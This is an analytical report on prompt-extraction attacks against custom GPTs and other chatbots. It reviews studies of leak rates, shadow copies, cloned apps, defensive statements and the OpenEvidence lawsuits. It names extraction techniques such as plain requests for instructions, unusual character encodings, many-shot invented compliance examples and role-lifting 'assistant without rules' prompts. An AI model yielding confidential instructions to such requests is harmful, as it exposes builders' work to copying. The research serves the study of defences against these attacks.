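### How closely shadow copies matched the originals

Wei and colleagues built shadow copies of 50 GPTs during their test of 10,000. They appear to have chosen the 50 from the 217 GPTs that leaked only to hand-refined requests. Each copy had the extracted instructions and the original's public name and description. The researchers gave both GPTs the original's conversation starters and scored how similar the answers were.

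A model seldom answers a question the same way twice, so even a perfect copy would score below 1. The researchers therefore also compared two answers from the original itself. They ran the same test on copies of the best-defended GPTs, which never recited their instructions but wrote a substitute set on request:

| Copy built from | What the score measures | Original against itself | Copy against original |
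|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted instructions | Meaning | 0.825 | 0.814 |
| Extracted instructions | Shared word order | 0.253 | 0.241 |
| Reconstructed instructions | Meaning | 0.808 | 0.768 |
| Reconstructed instructions | Shared word order | 0.321 | 0.205 |

The copies built from extracted instructions matched the originals almost as closely as the originals matched themselves. The average scores for similarity in meaning differed by 0.011, which is well within what chance could produce. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.1, so if each of the 50 GPTs contributed one independent score, the difference between the averages would be uncertain by about 0.04 either way. The copies may have been as good as the originals or slightly worse.

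The test doesn't show how much of the similarity came from the instructions. Many chatbots would give similar answers to a request for a cover letter, and the copies also used the originals' names and descriptions. A third set of GPTs, built from only the name and description, would have shown what the instructions added. The February 2024 survey compared its copies with similar GPTs, which scored much lower, but it covered only three originals.

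Reconstructed instructions produced weaker copies. Their answers were still fairly close in meaning, but the score for shared word order fell by more than a third. These averages seem to include the poorest reconstructions, which the researchers discarded afterwards. They kept a reconstruction if its score for meaning was within one standard deviation of the originals' average, which put the lower limit at about 0.66. About half passed, so a copier could usably imitate even many GPTs that had resisted every request for their actual instructions.

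### What a copy lacks

A copy lacks whatever the builder keeps outside the instructions, such as access to private services that require a key or login. It also lacks the knowledge files, unless the copier extracts them too or finds the same documents in public.

Most popular GPTs had neither of these protections. In the February 2024 survey, at least 4,866 of the 7,706 GPTs (63%) had no knowledge files or actions, so they consisted of instructions and tools that OpenAI offered to every builder. This minimum assumes that no GPT had both knowledge files and actions.

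A copier also starts without the original's users or store ranking. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the top 1% of GPTs accounted for 90% of daily conversations. The GPTs that OpenAI featured in each category had more than 100,000 conversations apiece, and the researchers think being featured drew more users to them. A new GPT with the same instructions would have had trouble getting noticed.

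Some duplicates were popular, though. On 20 March 2024, the GPTs ranked third and eighth in one category of OpenAI's store had identical instructions. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes two applications with nearly identical instructions but different creators. One had about 13 million conversations and the other had 4.2 million. The paper covers six platforms and doesn't say which one hosted this pair, or which application came first.

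### How many duplicates researchers found

Wei and colleagues looked for copying among the instructions they had extracted. They sorted the instructions into 106 groups by content, compared every pair within each group, and dropped pairs by the same builder. Of the remaining pairs, 119 scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning. Twelve of these also scored above 0.95 for both shared vocabulary and shared word order. The researchers call these 12 "identical", although pairs with these scores can still differ slightly.

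Ten of the 12 pairs were no longer accessible in the store when the researchers checked, and the other two were writing aids. The paper gives no reason for the removals, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI acted against copying. GPTs often disappeared for other reasons. Nearly a quarter of the popular GPTs chosen for the February 2024 survey were gone or private before the researchers could test them.

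The 119 pairs involve at most 238 GPTs, or 2.4% of the sample, but a sample this small misses most pairs. The researchers tested a tenth of the GPTs on their list and could detect a pair only if they had drawn both members. With a uniform draw, the chance of that is about 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so 12 pairs in the sample would imply roughly 1,200 in the full list. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the researchers drew from three usage groups instead of uniformly, and with so few pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of about 600 to 2,100.

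Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the popular GPTs in their February survey. They found that 45 GPTs (0.6%) had at least one near-duplicate at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and 91 (1.2%) did at 0.9. None of these GPTs shared a name with its match. Some matches were by the same author, who had adapted one GPT for slightly different uses, such as translating into English and into Chinese. The researchers don't say how many, so at most 45 GPTs could have involved copying between builders at the 0.95 threshold.

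They nevertheless conclude that easy extraction "has led to significant plagiarism". Their figures for instructions don't support such a strong statement, and elsewhere in the paper they write that few creators replicate existing GPTs. Duplicated names and descriptions were more common. More than 700 of the 10,000 GPTs shared a name and a near-identical description with another GPT in the store.

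In weekly tests of the top 500 GPTs, an average of 14 GPTs a week had a near-duplicate, but for about seven of them the match was between refusals rather than instructions.

### Cloned instructions and cloned descriptions

Xie and colleagues searched a much larger collection of 785,129 applications on six platforms. They counted 9,575 cloned applications, most of them identified by their public descriptions. They found 8,765 applications with a description identical to another's, but only 1,058 with identical instructions. In the GPT Store, 7,570 applications had identical descriptions and 36 had identical instructions. Anyone can copy a description from a store page, so most of these clones required no extraction.

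The 36 GPTs with identical instructions are a larger share than the paper suggests. Xie and colleagues report the share as 0.01% of 662,294 GPTs, but for their next test they had instructions of at least 50 characters for only 10,358. OpenAI doesn't display instructions, so the researchers probably had no text for most of the others. The 36 are about 0.35% of those 10,358.

That next test looked for instructions that differed by only a few characters. It used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another:

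similarity = 1 − distance ÷ length of the longer text

Xie and colleagues flagged pairs that scored at least 0.95 but were not identical. For two texts of 500 characters, this allows up to 25 changes. A second test compared meaning, also with a threshold of 0.95, and included identical texts. It covered only instructions of 50 to 512 characters, because the model that made the comparison couldn't handle longer ones:

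| Platform | Nearly the same characters | Nearly the same meaning, short instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 22 of 10,358 (0.2%) | 92 of 1,930 (4.8%) |
| Poe | 188 of 5,177 (3.6%) | 258 of 3,092 (8.3%) |
| FlowGPT | 1,396 of 23,906 (5.8%) | 1,705 of 5,129 (33.2%) |

The rate of near-copies on Poe was about 17 times the rate in the GPT Store. Many builders on Poe publish their prompts, so one likely explanation is that people copy prompts more often when they can simply read them.

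Xie and colleagues also inspected 370 of the cloned applications by hand and found that 18 (4.9%) broke platform rules, mostly by promoting inappropriate content. In their summary they mention finding malware, but their breakdown of the inspected applications lists none.

### Why a match does not prove extraction

Short instructions can match by coincidence. Two people who each write one sentence telling a GPT to correct spelling will probably choose many of the same words. Wei and colleagues found that very brief instructions produced high similarity scores without any sign of copying. OpenAI's shared preamble raises the scores further if researchers leave it in.

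The higher rates in the test for similar meaning may partly reflect this. That test was limited to short instructions, and short instructions for the same common task can't differ much in meaning. The test would also detect a stolen text that had been reworded, but its score can't distinguish such copying from independent writing.

Longer instructions can also match for innocent reasons. OpenAI's GPT Builder assistant drafted instructions for many people, and it could have given similar drafts to two builders who asked for the same kind of GPT. Other builders may have started from the same published prompt. One person could also have published both matching GPTs from different accounts, and a filter based on the builder's name would miss this.

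Even when one builder did copy another, matching text doesn't show who wrote it first or how the copier got it. The original builder might have posted it online or shared it with a colleague. Proof of extraction would normally come from a record of the conversation in which the GPT revealed its instructions, but builders can't see those records.

### What a copied builder could do

Xie and colleagues advise builders to watch for replicas and report them to the platform. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues want stores to make reporting easier and to check for similar applications themselves. The platform can do this much better than builders can, because it holds every application's instructions and can compare them directly. A builder can see only the suspected copy's name, description and answers, and might have to extract its instructions to prove that they match the builder's own.

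US copyright law protects the wording of a text but not the method it describes, so a builder has a stronger claim against someone who copies the instructions word for word than against someone who rewrites them. The reconstructed shadow copies suggest that rewritten instructions can preserve much of an application's behaviour. A builder whose instructions are only a sentence or two may have trouble claiming copyright in them at all.

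Trade-secret law can protect the information itself, even if someone rewords it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The owner must also show misappropriation, for instance that someone acquired the secret by improper means.

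The extraction studies make both conditions harder for the builder of a custom GPT to meet. The builders of most GPTs that Wei and colleagues tested had not taken even the precaution of adding a defensive statement. Because a plain request works on most popular GPTs, a defendant can also argue that anyone could readily discover the instructions. The builder would have to answer that such a request is not a proper means of discovering them. A lawsuit filed in 2025 raised that question about a different kind of product.

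### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs a medical chatbot for doctors. The chatbot is a stand-alone product, not a custom GPT, so OpenEvidence both wrote the system prompt and controlled the platform. On 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Mullie registered in September 2024 with the identification number of a medical professional in Florida, and that in November he sent the chatbot dozens of requests for its system prompt, many disguised as medical questions. OpenEvidence sued for trade-secret theft, computer fraud, circumvention of copyright protection, breach of contract and unfair competition.

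OpenEvidence listed the measures it took to keep its prompt secret. Employees signed confidentiality agreements, and only a handful could see the prompt. The terms of use prohibited extracting it, and the company had trained its model to resist extraction, which the builder of a custom GPT can't do.

The complaint is much less definite about whether the requests worked. It quotes several of Mullie's messages but none of the chatbot's replies. OpenEvidence alleged only "on information and belief" that the defendants had obtained all or part of the prompt and used it to improve their own product. The phrase means that a party believes something but does not know it first-hand.

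On 16 June, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the requests came from a single 15-minute chat, and the chatbot replied, in varying words, that the question was outside its scope. The defendants argued that the trade-secret statute covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, not a failed attempt to get one. They also objected that OpenEvidence had not shown the prompt to the court, even under seal, or explained which parts of it deserved protection.

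Pathway Medical replied that Mullie was a licensed Canadian doctor with no US identification number and had registered with his real name and email address. It accused OpenEvidence's own staff of using invalid numbers to try Pathway's product. The court made no finding on either side's allegations.

The copyright claim concerned a law against bypassing technical locks on protected works. Pathway Medical cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office concluded that the law did not stop researchers from using adversarial prompts. The Office was advising on research exemptions, not deciding a dispute between competitors. But if a request typed into an ordinary chat box does not bypass a lock, that is probably true no matter who types it.

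OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint on 21 August, and the defendants' response was due on 28 October, according to Perko's *Defending the Algorithm™*. By then another company, Doximity, had announced it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar allegations, and it dropped the Pathway case on 23 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could raise the same claims again, and it said it would do so in the Doximity case.

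### What remained of the trade-secret claim

Doximity and its co-defendants argued that a system prompt is not secret if anyone can ask the chatbot for it. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, compares this to arguing that a device can't be a trade secret if a competitor can buy one and take it apart. OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade-secret and copyright claims, so the court never decided whether extracting a prompt counts as improper means.

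The contract claim survived a motion to dismiss. At that stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had broken the contract. The defendants admitted causing queries about a system prompt to be submitted to OpenEvidence's platform, but this did not amount to admitting that they obtained the prompt. The companies then settled, as Hughes (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

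OpenEvidence's third suit involved a way of copying that doesn't require the prompt. The company accused Veracity Health of asking more than 600 carefully chosen questions and using the answers to build a model that imitated OpenEvidence's. Its claims were based on contract, false advertising and unfair competition, not trade-secret theft. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that this case also settled.

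Steptoe suggests that developers write strong terms of use, since the contract claim lasted longest. That advice is less useful to the builder of a custom GPT. OpenEvidence could enforce its own terms against its users, and its server logs showed what Mullie had typed. People who use a custom GPT agree to OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI keeps the conversations, so the builder may have no contract to enforce and no evidence of what a user typed.

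## Whether custom GPTs leaked less as models improved

Two changes during 2024 gave reason to expect fewer leaks. First, OpenAI began training its models to rank the platform's and the builder's instructions above the user's requests. Zheng and colleagues trace this "instruction hierarchy" to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, and give the order as system, then user, then tools. Second, builders had time to learn that instructions leaked, and some were copying each other's defensive statements.

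The training should help most when a user's request conflicts with the builder's instructions. A model that ranks the builder above the user should refuse to reveal instructions the builder has called secret, but it has no instruction to refuse if the builder wrote nothing about secrecy. About 78% of the 10,000 GPTs tested in 2024 had no defensive statement, so even perfect obedience to builders would have left the leak rate near 78%. To lower it further, OpenAI would have had to train its models to treat every builder's text as confidential.

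OpenAI can move every GPT to a new model at once, but a builder who becomes more cautious protects only the GPTs they go back and edit.

### A random sample in early 2025

Ogundoyin and colleagues took a random 5% sample of BeeTrove, a public dataset of 349,000 GPTs collected by March 2024. Of the 16,717 GPTs in the sample, 14,904 were still available. The GPTs dated from November 2023 to January 2024, so the study shows how early GPTs fared about a year later, on whatever model OpenAI was then running.

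The leak rate comes from 4,648 of the 14,904 GPTs. The researchers scored all the GPTs in seven categories, but only 200 from each of the two largest groups, "Other" and the uncategorised GPTs, which together held about 10,000. Each sample of 200 consisted of the group's 100 most popular GPTs, its 50 least popular and 50 chosen at random.

The researchers give the overall rate as 92.20% in their abstract and 92.90% in the body of the paper. The category counts add up to 4,318 leaks among 4,648 GPTs, so 92.90% is correct. The workshop version, *Unsafe by Design?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025), repeats both figures, with the lower one in the abstract and the higher one in a chart. The difference matters little, since the 95% Wilson interval of 92.1% to 93.6% contains both. Testing so few GPTs from the two largest categories also made little difference, since weighting every category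 by its real size gives 92.8%.

Rates by category ranged from 88.5% for image-generation GPTs to 95.3% for programming GPTs. If all nine categories had the same true rate, chance would produce differences this large about one time in twelve, so they are weak evidence that some kinds of GPT were safer.

The team used one fixed, plain request and scored each GPT as leaking or not. They don't describe checking whether a reply contained all of the instructions, so partial leaks may have counted. On the other hand, some of the 330 GPTs that didn't leak would probably have done so in response to a different kind of request.

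In the workshop version, Ogundoyin and colleagues advise builders to prevent leaks by putting their instructions in the platform's dedicated system message, where users can't see them. A custom GPT's instructions are already there, but 92.9% of the GPTs leaked them.

### Popularity and age

Ogundoyin and colleagues ranked the GPTs in each category by a popularity score that combined conversations, ratings and reviews. They compared the top 35%, middle 30% and bottom 35% of each ranking and concluded that less popular GPTs were generally more vulnerable.

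This is hard to check for instructions because the paper shows the three groups' rates as bars without numbers. It does give ranges, such as 0.63% to 99.25% for the top group and 1.87% to 98.19% for the bottom one, but they pool seven tests. Most of those tests concerned harmful content such as phishing emails, so the ranges can't show which group leaked more instructions.

A high rank also didn't require many users. The GPT ranked tenth of 769 in the productivity category had 200 conversations and five reviews, all with the maximum rating. The "top 35%" of that category therefore included GPTs that few people had opened, and is weak evidence about the most heavily used ones.

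The researchers also plotted the cumulative number of vulnerable GPTs by creation date and found that the curve flattened in January 2024. They suggested that better moderation or building practices might have reduced the risk. They also noted that people might simply have been creating fewer GPTs, which would flatten the curve even if every GPT leaked. Identifying a real trend would require the share of each month's new GPTs that leaked, which the researchers don't report.

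### The comparison with OpenAI's base models

Ogundoyin and colleagues sent the same requests to eight ordinary ChatGPT models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. They scored none of the eight as leaking instructions, and took this as evidence that customisation makes a model more vulnerable.

The test doesn't support that conclusion for instructions. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation contains no builder's text to leak, and the request referred to OpenAI's preamble for custom GPTs, which ordinary ChatGPT doesn't have. The result also can't show that newer models protect builders better. Testing that would have required giving each of the eight models the same builder's instructions and then asking for them.

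The researchers tried to find out which model each custom GPT used by asking it. Of the 21 GPTs that resisted all seven tests, six answered GPT-4 Turbo, four answered GPT-4 and 11 did not identify their model. Of the 114 that failed all seven, 81 answered GPT-4 Turbo and 33 answered GPT-4. Since resistant and vulnerable GPTs named the same models, the researchers concluded that the builders' precautions explained the difference.

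That may be right, but a model's output about itself is poor evidence. Some of the models that Zheng and colleagues questioned couldn't name their developer correctly. Ogundoyin and colleagues also reason that these GPTs predate GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and that GPTs built on newer models might resist extraction better. But a GPT doesn't keep the model it started with, so many of the GPTs that named an older model may well have been running on GPT-4o.

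The model could even have changed during the study. The researchers had two accounts with a combined limit of 100 prompts every three hours, so sending seven requests to each of 4,648 GPTs would take about six continuous weeks.

### The top-ranked GPTs later in 2025

At the end of November 2025, Wu and colleagues posted a study of the 96 GPTs at the top of OpenAI's store, 12 in each of eight categories. Their plain request was almost the same as the one used on the random sample, which makes the two sets of results unusually easy to compare:

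| Category | Random sample, early 2025 | Top 12, later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 366 of 384 (95.3%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) |
| Productivity | 725 of 769 (94.3%) | 10 of 12 (83.3%) |
| Education | 852 of 913 (93.3%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) |
| Research and analysis | 537 of 578 (92.9%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Writing | 429 of 465 (92.3%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Lifestyle | 868 of 947 (91.7%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) |
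| Image generation | 170 of 192 (88.5%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Uncategorised and "Other" | 371 of 400 (92.8%) | not tested |
| Made by OpenAI | not a separate category | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| All | 4,318 of 4,648 (92.9%) | 77 of 96 (80.2%) |

The top-ranked GPTs leaked less in six of the seven shared categories. Their overall rate falls to 65 of 84, or 77.4%, without OpenAI's own GPTs, all of which leaked. The gap between the two studies is too large to be chance. Models may have improved between the tests, or builders of successful GPTs may have taken more care because they had more to lose. The two studies can't separate these explanations.

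Wu and colleagues then tried twelve more techniques on the 19 GPTs that had refused. Three well-known ones, including telling the model to act as an assistant without rules, worked on none of them. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained its models on these requests. That would be an improvement in the models, although the 19 were also the GPTs most likely to have good defensive statements.

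Newer techniques did much better. Of the 19 on which the plain request had failed, requests in an unusual character encoding worked on 12 (63.2%), and requests that followed a long series of invented examples of compliance worked on 16 (84.2%). Adding those 16 to the 77 from the plain request gives 93 of 96 (96.9%). The total for all techniques combined could be higher, because the researchers report each technique separately and another one may have worked on the last three.

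The researchers started every attempt in a new chat with ChatGPT's memory switched off. In pilot runs, a GPT that recognised one extraction request had become more likely to refuse the next one in the same conversation. A casual user who keeps asking in one chat may therefore succeed less often than the researchers did.

The paper lists the models behind custom GPTs as "currently GPT-4o, GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking" but doesn't record which one answered in each test. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the description must date from after that, though some of the tests may have been run earlier.

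### Tool and file details

Wu and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for extracting details of tools and knowledge files. Their tests covered three built-in tools, 40 custom tools (OpenAI's "actions") and the 24 files described earlier. They asked each GPT in plain terms to describe its tools or files, along with the functions and parameters involved, and counted a success if it gave those details.

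The 100% figure is less alarming than it seems. The details of built-in tools were never a builder's secret, because those tools are the same in every GPT and OpenAI describes them publicly. A custom tool's name and parameters can help someone copy the GPT, but they don't include the outside service's data. The figure also covers only GPTs that had already leaked their instructions, because the researchers used those instructions to identify which GPTs had custom tools or files.

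The request also worked 100% of the time when the ChatGPT desktop application read it from another program's window. A user who wants the details gains little from this, because typing the request into the chat worked just as often.

### Defensive statements added to copies

The same team rebuilt some of the GPTs from the extracted material and added defensive statements. The statement for the instructions described them as a protected secret, listed common kinds of extraction request and supplied a harmless text to give instead. Another statement forbade the GPT to reveal the names or details of its tools and files. The printed percentages fit a set of 27 copies:

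| Target | Without added statements | With added statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, most successful of 13 kinds of request | 96.3% | 0% |
| Custom tool and file details, asked in the chat | 100% | 7.4% |
| Custom tool and file details, asked through another program | 100% | 22.2% |

This is much better than in the 2024 sample, where about 95% of GPTs with defensive statements eventually leaked. Training that made models more obedient to builders could explain the improvement. But the researchers didn't test the same statements on an older model, so the statements' wording could equally explain it.

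None of the 27 copies leaked, but the 95% Wilson interval for the leak rate still reaches 12.5%, or about one GPT in eight. More importantly, all the copies had the same statement, which the researchers had written with these kinds of request in mind. They didn't test it against requests designed by someone who had studied the statement and was trying to get round it. An attacker could now design such requests, because the researchers have published the wording.

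Wu and colleagues present the statements as a proof of concept and leave their effect on ordinary usefulness for later work. There could well be some effect, because a GPT that is never allowed to name its files can't cite the document an answer came from.

### Why the yearly figures are not a trend

Lined up by date, the published figures of 97.2%, 98.8%, 92.2% and 80.2% look like a decline that begins in 2025. The studies behind them differ in so many ways that the decline may not exist:

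| Study | When tested | GPTs | Requests | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Late 2023 | 216, mostly from one directory | Up to three attempts | 97.2% |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 | 7,706 popular ones | One plain request | 87.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | July to October 2024 | 10,000 from three usage groups | Up to 20 automatic attempts, then work by hand | 98.9% |
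| Ogundoyin and colleagues | Early 2025 | 4,648, created by January 2024 | One plain request | 92.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 96 at the top of the store | One plain request | 80.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | The same 96 | Plain request, then the best further technique | 96.9% |

The table uses the totals that follow from each study's counts, which is why two of them differ slightly from the published figures.

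Most of the apparent fall disappears when the studies are grouped by how hard the researchers tried. Those who kept trying extracted the instructions of 97% to 99% of GPTs in 2023, 2024 and 2025. A single plain request worked on 87% of GPTs in 2024, and on 93% and 80% in 2025. The 80% figure was for the most successful GPTs.

The studies also defined a successful extraction differently. Yu and colleagues in 2023 would have counted a GPT that recited only OpenAI's preamble as a failed extraction, while Wei and colleagues in 2024 would have counted it as a leak.

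Even with identical samples and tests, a lower rate wouldn't show that models had improved, because builders' defences also affect it. The overall rate combines two groups of GPTs:

leak rate = d × r + (1 − d) × u

Here d is the share of GPTs with a defensive statement, r is the leak rate among those GPTs, and u is the leak rate among the rest. For open requests in the 2024 sample, d was 21.6%, r was 77.5% and u was 100%, which gives an overall leak rate of 95.1%.

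Suppose that u was still 100% for the top-ranked GPTs in 2025. Their leak rate of 80.2% could then mean that builders had become more careful, with 88% of the GPTs having defensive statements that worked no better than in 2024. Or it could mean that the statements or the models had become much better, with only 21.6% of the GPTs having such statements, as in 2024, but just 8% of those leaking. Both extremes overstate the change needed, because the 2024 figure was based on up to ten attempts and the 2025 figure on a single request. Some mixture of the two is more likely, but the overall rate isn't enough to determine it.

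### What a valid comparison would hold fixed

To measure the effect of the model, a researcher would give the same set of instructions to successive OpenAI models and keep everything else the same, including the requests, the number of attempts, the tools switched on and the rule for success. Half the instructions should include a defensive statement, because the training should help those most. The researcher would know the true text and could check whether each reply was complete.

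Measuring how exposed builders are in practice requires a different study that sends the same requests to a new random sample of the store's GPTs each year. About 540 GPTs a year would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 93% to 88%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues came closest with weekly tests of the 500 most popular GPTs, but those tests ended in August 2024.

Zheng and colleagues gave the same 1,168-token prompt to four models from different companies and allowed three attempts at extraction. With the older handwritten requests from *Raccoon*, the best extraction scored 0.950 for similarity in meaning on DeepSeek V3, 0.941 on Gemini Flash, 0.757 on Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.701 on GPT-4o. The choice of model therefore matters, but the comparison included no earlier OpenAI model, so GPT-4o's low score doesn't show that OpenAI's models had improved.

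### Assistants and agents in 2026

In January 2026, Zheng and colleagues examined 41 commercial models through a programming interface, not custom GPTs. An automated agent chose among different kinds of request and had up to 20 attempts per model. It succeeded on all 41, according to the researchers' consistency test.

That 100% isn't comparable with the rates for custom GPTs. Only one model, Grok, returned text that the researchers classed as verbatim. For 68% of the models, they obtained only a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. A model reached this way may have little or no hidden prompt and could produce that kind of description from its training alone.

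The models differed in how much effort extraction took. Of the 41 models, 33 gave up their instructions after a single question about themselves, and eight needed a longer conversation. Models available only through their makers' services took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 1.3 for versions that outside developers had modified. This suggests that companies can slow extraction, even if they can't yet prevent it.

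The June 2026 text of the same paper also covers five working assistants. With 15 attempts on each assistant, the extracted prompts scored from 0.621 for the programming tool Cursor to 0.872 for Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's source code is public, so the researchers could compare the extracted prompt with the real one.

Also in 2026, Li and colleagues reported tests of a GPT-4o chatbot with 150 different system prompts, and of six agents that operate phones, websites or computers. They measured the share of a prompt's important terms that each extraction attempt recovered. On the chatbot, simple requests recovered 16.5% on average and the team's own method recovered 30.9%. On the agents, simple requests recovered none, while the team's method recovered between 4.0% and 76.9%.

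The chatbot and the agents used the same model, so the difference came from the surrounding system. An agent shows the user its actions rather than its full reply, and in these tests it had to read the extraction request from a web page. A custom GPT has neither obstacle, because the user types directly to the model and sees what it writes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the newest models.

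In tests by Li and colleagues, an explicit order to keep the prompt secret protected the prompt's details much better than its general purpose. The order reduced their method's recovery of important terms from 49.9% to 14.6%, but similarity in overall meaning fell only from 81.4% to 72.6%.

Neither of these studies tested custom GPTs, but Yang and colleagues did in their six-platform study, reported in June 2026. Their results, which do not name the platforms, put the leak rate for custom GPTs between 81.0% and 93.5%. That range includes the 89.8% found in February 2024, but they tested a new sample and did not retest GPTs from an earlier study.

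## What platforms promised, what they repaired, and the end of custom GPTs

Whether these leaks were a failure by OpenAI depends partly on what it told builders. In its launch announcement, builder guide and overview of GPTs, OpenAI did not promise that a GPT's instructions would stay secret. But it hid the instructions from users and later restricted who could download the files, so builders had some reason to expect more protection than they got.

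### What OpenAI told builders

OpenAI's plainest statement was the warning about file leaks that The Decoder reported in November 2023. About a week after the launch, it began appearing when builders uploaded files, so anyone who had already uploaded theirs would have missed it. The warning didn't mention instructions.

OpenAI's 2026 guide to creating GPTs neither promises secrecy nor warns that instructions and files can leak. It recommends knowledge files for "internal content", among other things, and advises builders who want a GPT to quote from its files to say so in the instructions. Qi and colleagues got all 25 of the GPTs they tested to quote from their files, but a builder could easily conclude from OpenAI's advice that a GPT won't do this unless its instructions call for it.

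The privacy section of OpenAI's overview of GPTs explains when OpenAI may train models on users' conversations, that builders can't read those conversations, and that outside services may receive part of what a user types. It doesn't discuss what users can learn about a builder's work.

Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, a GPT's instructions are the builder's own content. This settles ownership between the builder and OpenAI, but it doesn't make the instructions secret. Another clause in the terms may help someone who extracts them. The *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the clause as allowing a GPT's users to "use, store, copy, display, distribute, prepare derivative works of" the builder's content, to the extent that the GPT's output includes it.

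The clause is clearly meant for ordinary use, since without it someone who got a recipe from a cookery GPT might need the builder's permission to copy it. But the quoted wording doesn't distinguish between a recipe and instructions the GPT has recited. Someone who published a copy of a GPT could therefore argue that the builder had licensed it by accepting OpenAI's terms. The builder could reply that the licence was never meant to cover text obtained by trickery. It is hard to predict which argument a court would prefer.

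ConductAtlas also records a clause that makes builders "solely responsible", as between them and OpenAI, for a GPT's content and configuration.

OpenAI's workspaces for organisations had the nearest thing to a confidentiality setting. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists separate permissions to chat with a GPT, view its settings and edit it. The permission to view settings controls access to a settings page, and OpenAI doesn't claim that it limits what the model will write. A colleague who has permission only to chat can still ask the GPT for its instructions, though its builder could reasonably expect the settings to stay private.

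OpenAI hid every builder's instructions without asking, but Poe went further and let builders choose whether to hide their prompts. Poe's option only kept the prompt off the application's public page, though a builder who chose it could easily have expected more protection. Most of the Poe applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their prompts.

### What the Model Spec asks of the model

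The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, a developer's instructions should take precedence over a user's when the two conflict. FavTutor, a tutoring website, summarised the first version as applying this to confidentiality too, so that a model should deflect requests for its prompt if the developer has told it not to reveal it, word for word or in paraphrase.

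OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this ranking as an instruction to the model, which doesn't guarantee builders that the model will follow it. In the 2024 test, most of the GPTs with defensive statements still leaked eventually.

The rule that FavTutor describes also applies only when the developer has asked for secrecy, and most builders in that test had not. OpenAI's passage on precedence refers to developers in "API use cases", meaning those who reach the model through its programming interface, but people build custom GPTs inside ChatGPT. OpenAI may well give these builders the same standing, though the passage doesn't establish that.

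### What researchers reported and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded to several reports of leaks, usually by closing one route while others stayed open:

| Who reported it | What outsiders could get | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Users and The Decoder | Original files, by asking for them | Warned builders, and later blocked direct downloads |
| Yu and colleagues | File names, file sizes and action schemas from the programming interface | Restricted the queries that returned them |
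| Adversa AI | Prompts, the names of outside services and the contents of documents | Said that it had patched the flaws |
| Shen and colleagues | Original files through copies, and file data in store records and network messages | Acknowledged the report |

The restriction that followed Yu's report didn't cover the start-up messages, and whatever OpenAI patched after Adversa AI's report didn't stop GPTs from reciting their instructions.

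Direct file downloads, which worked in November 2023, no longer worked when Shen and colleagues ran their tests, so OpenAI had evidently added its permission check in the meantime. The check was probably in place by February 2024, because Shen and colleagues blame it for the failed downloads in that month's survey. But users could still download copies of the files.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI fixed this. Shen and colleagues write that OpenAI acknowledged their report but don't mention a repair, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced one. In *Exploring a Non-Revealing Prompt Structure in Custom GPT*, on OpenAI's community forum, a user asserted that anyone could download a GPT's files when the data-analysis tool was on. The post mentions the o3 model, so it probably dates from 2025, but the user didn't describe a test.

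According to the title of a thread on OpenAI's community forum, last active in September 2026, Code Interpreter worked only for a GPT's creator when knowledge files were attached. That would have prevented strangers from downloading the files, but it is unclear from the title whether this was a deliberate restriction or a malfunction. Outsiders will no longer be able to check once OpenAI retires custom GPTs.

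### Which leaks code could stop

A server can check who is asking for a file before sending it. If the check is sound, its result doesn't depend on how the user words the request, and it protects every GPT at once. OpenAI could similarly have removed file titles from the start-up messages without changing the model.

These are familiar problems in web security. Shen and colleagues cite industry rankings that put broken access control first among the risks to web applications and excessive data exposure third among those to programming interfaces. They recommend that OpenAI redesign its interface so that its servers don't send unneeded data. For the start-up messages, they could suggest only that builders give files random names, which would hide the titles but not the number or size of the files.

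Copies of files are harder to control, because Code Interpreter is partly meant to make new files from old ones. A server that withheld everything derived from Levels.fyi's salary spreadsheet would also withhold the charts the company's GPT was built to draw. One that blocked only exact duplicates would miss a file the model had converted to another format, as happened in Yu's tests. OpenAI could have stopped the downloads completely by letting Code Interpreter give files only to the builder, but users would then have lost the useful downloads too.

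No permission check can protect the instructions in this way, because the model has to read them. OpenAI could only make leaks less likely, by training the model to refuse or by filtering its replies.

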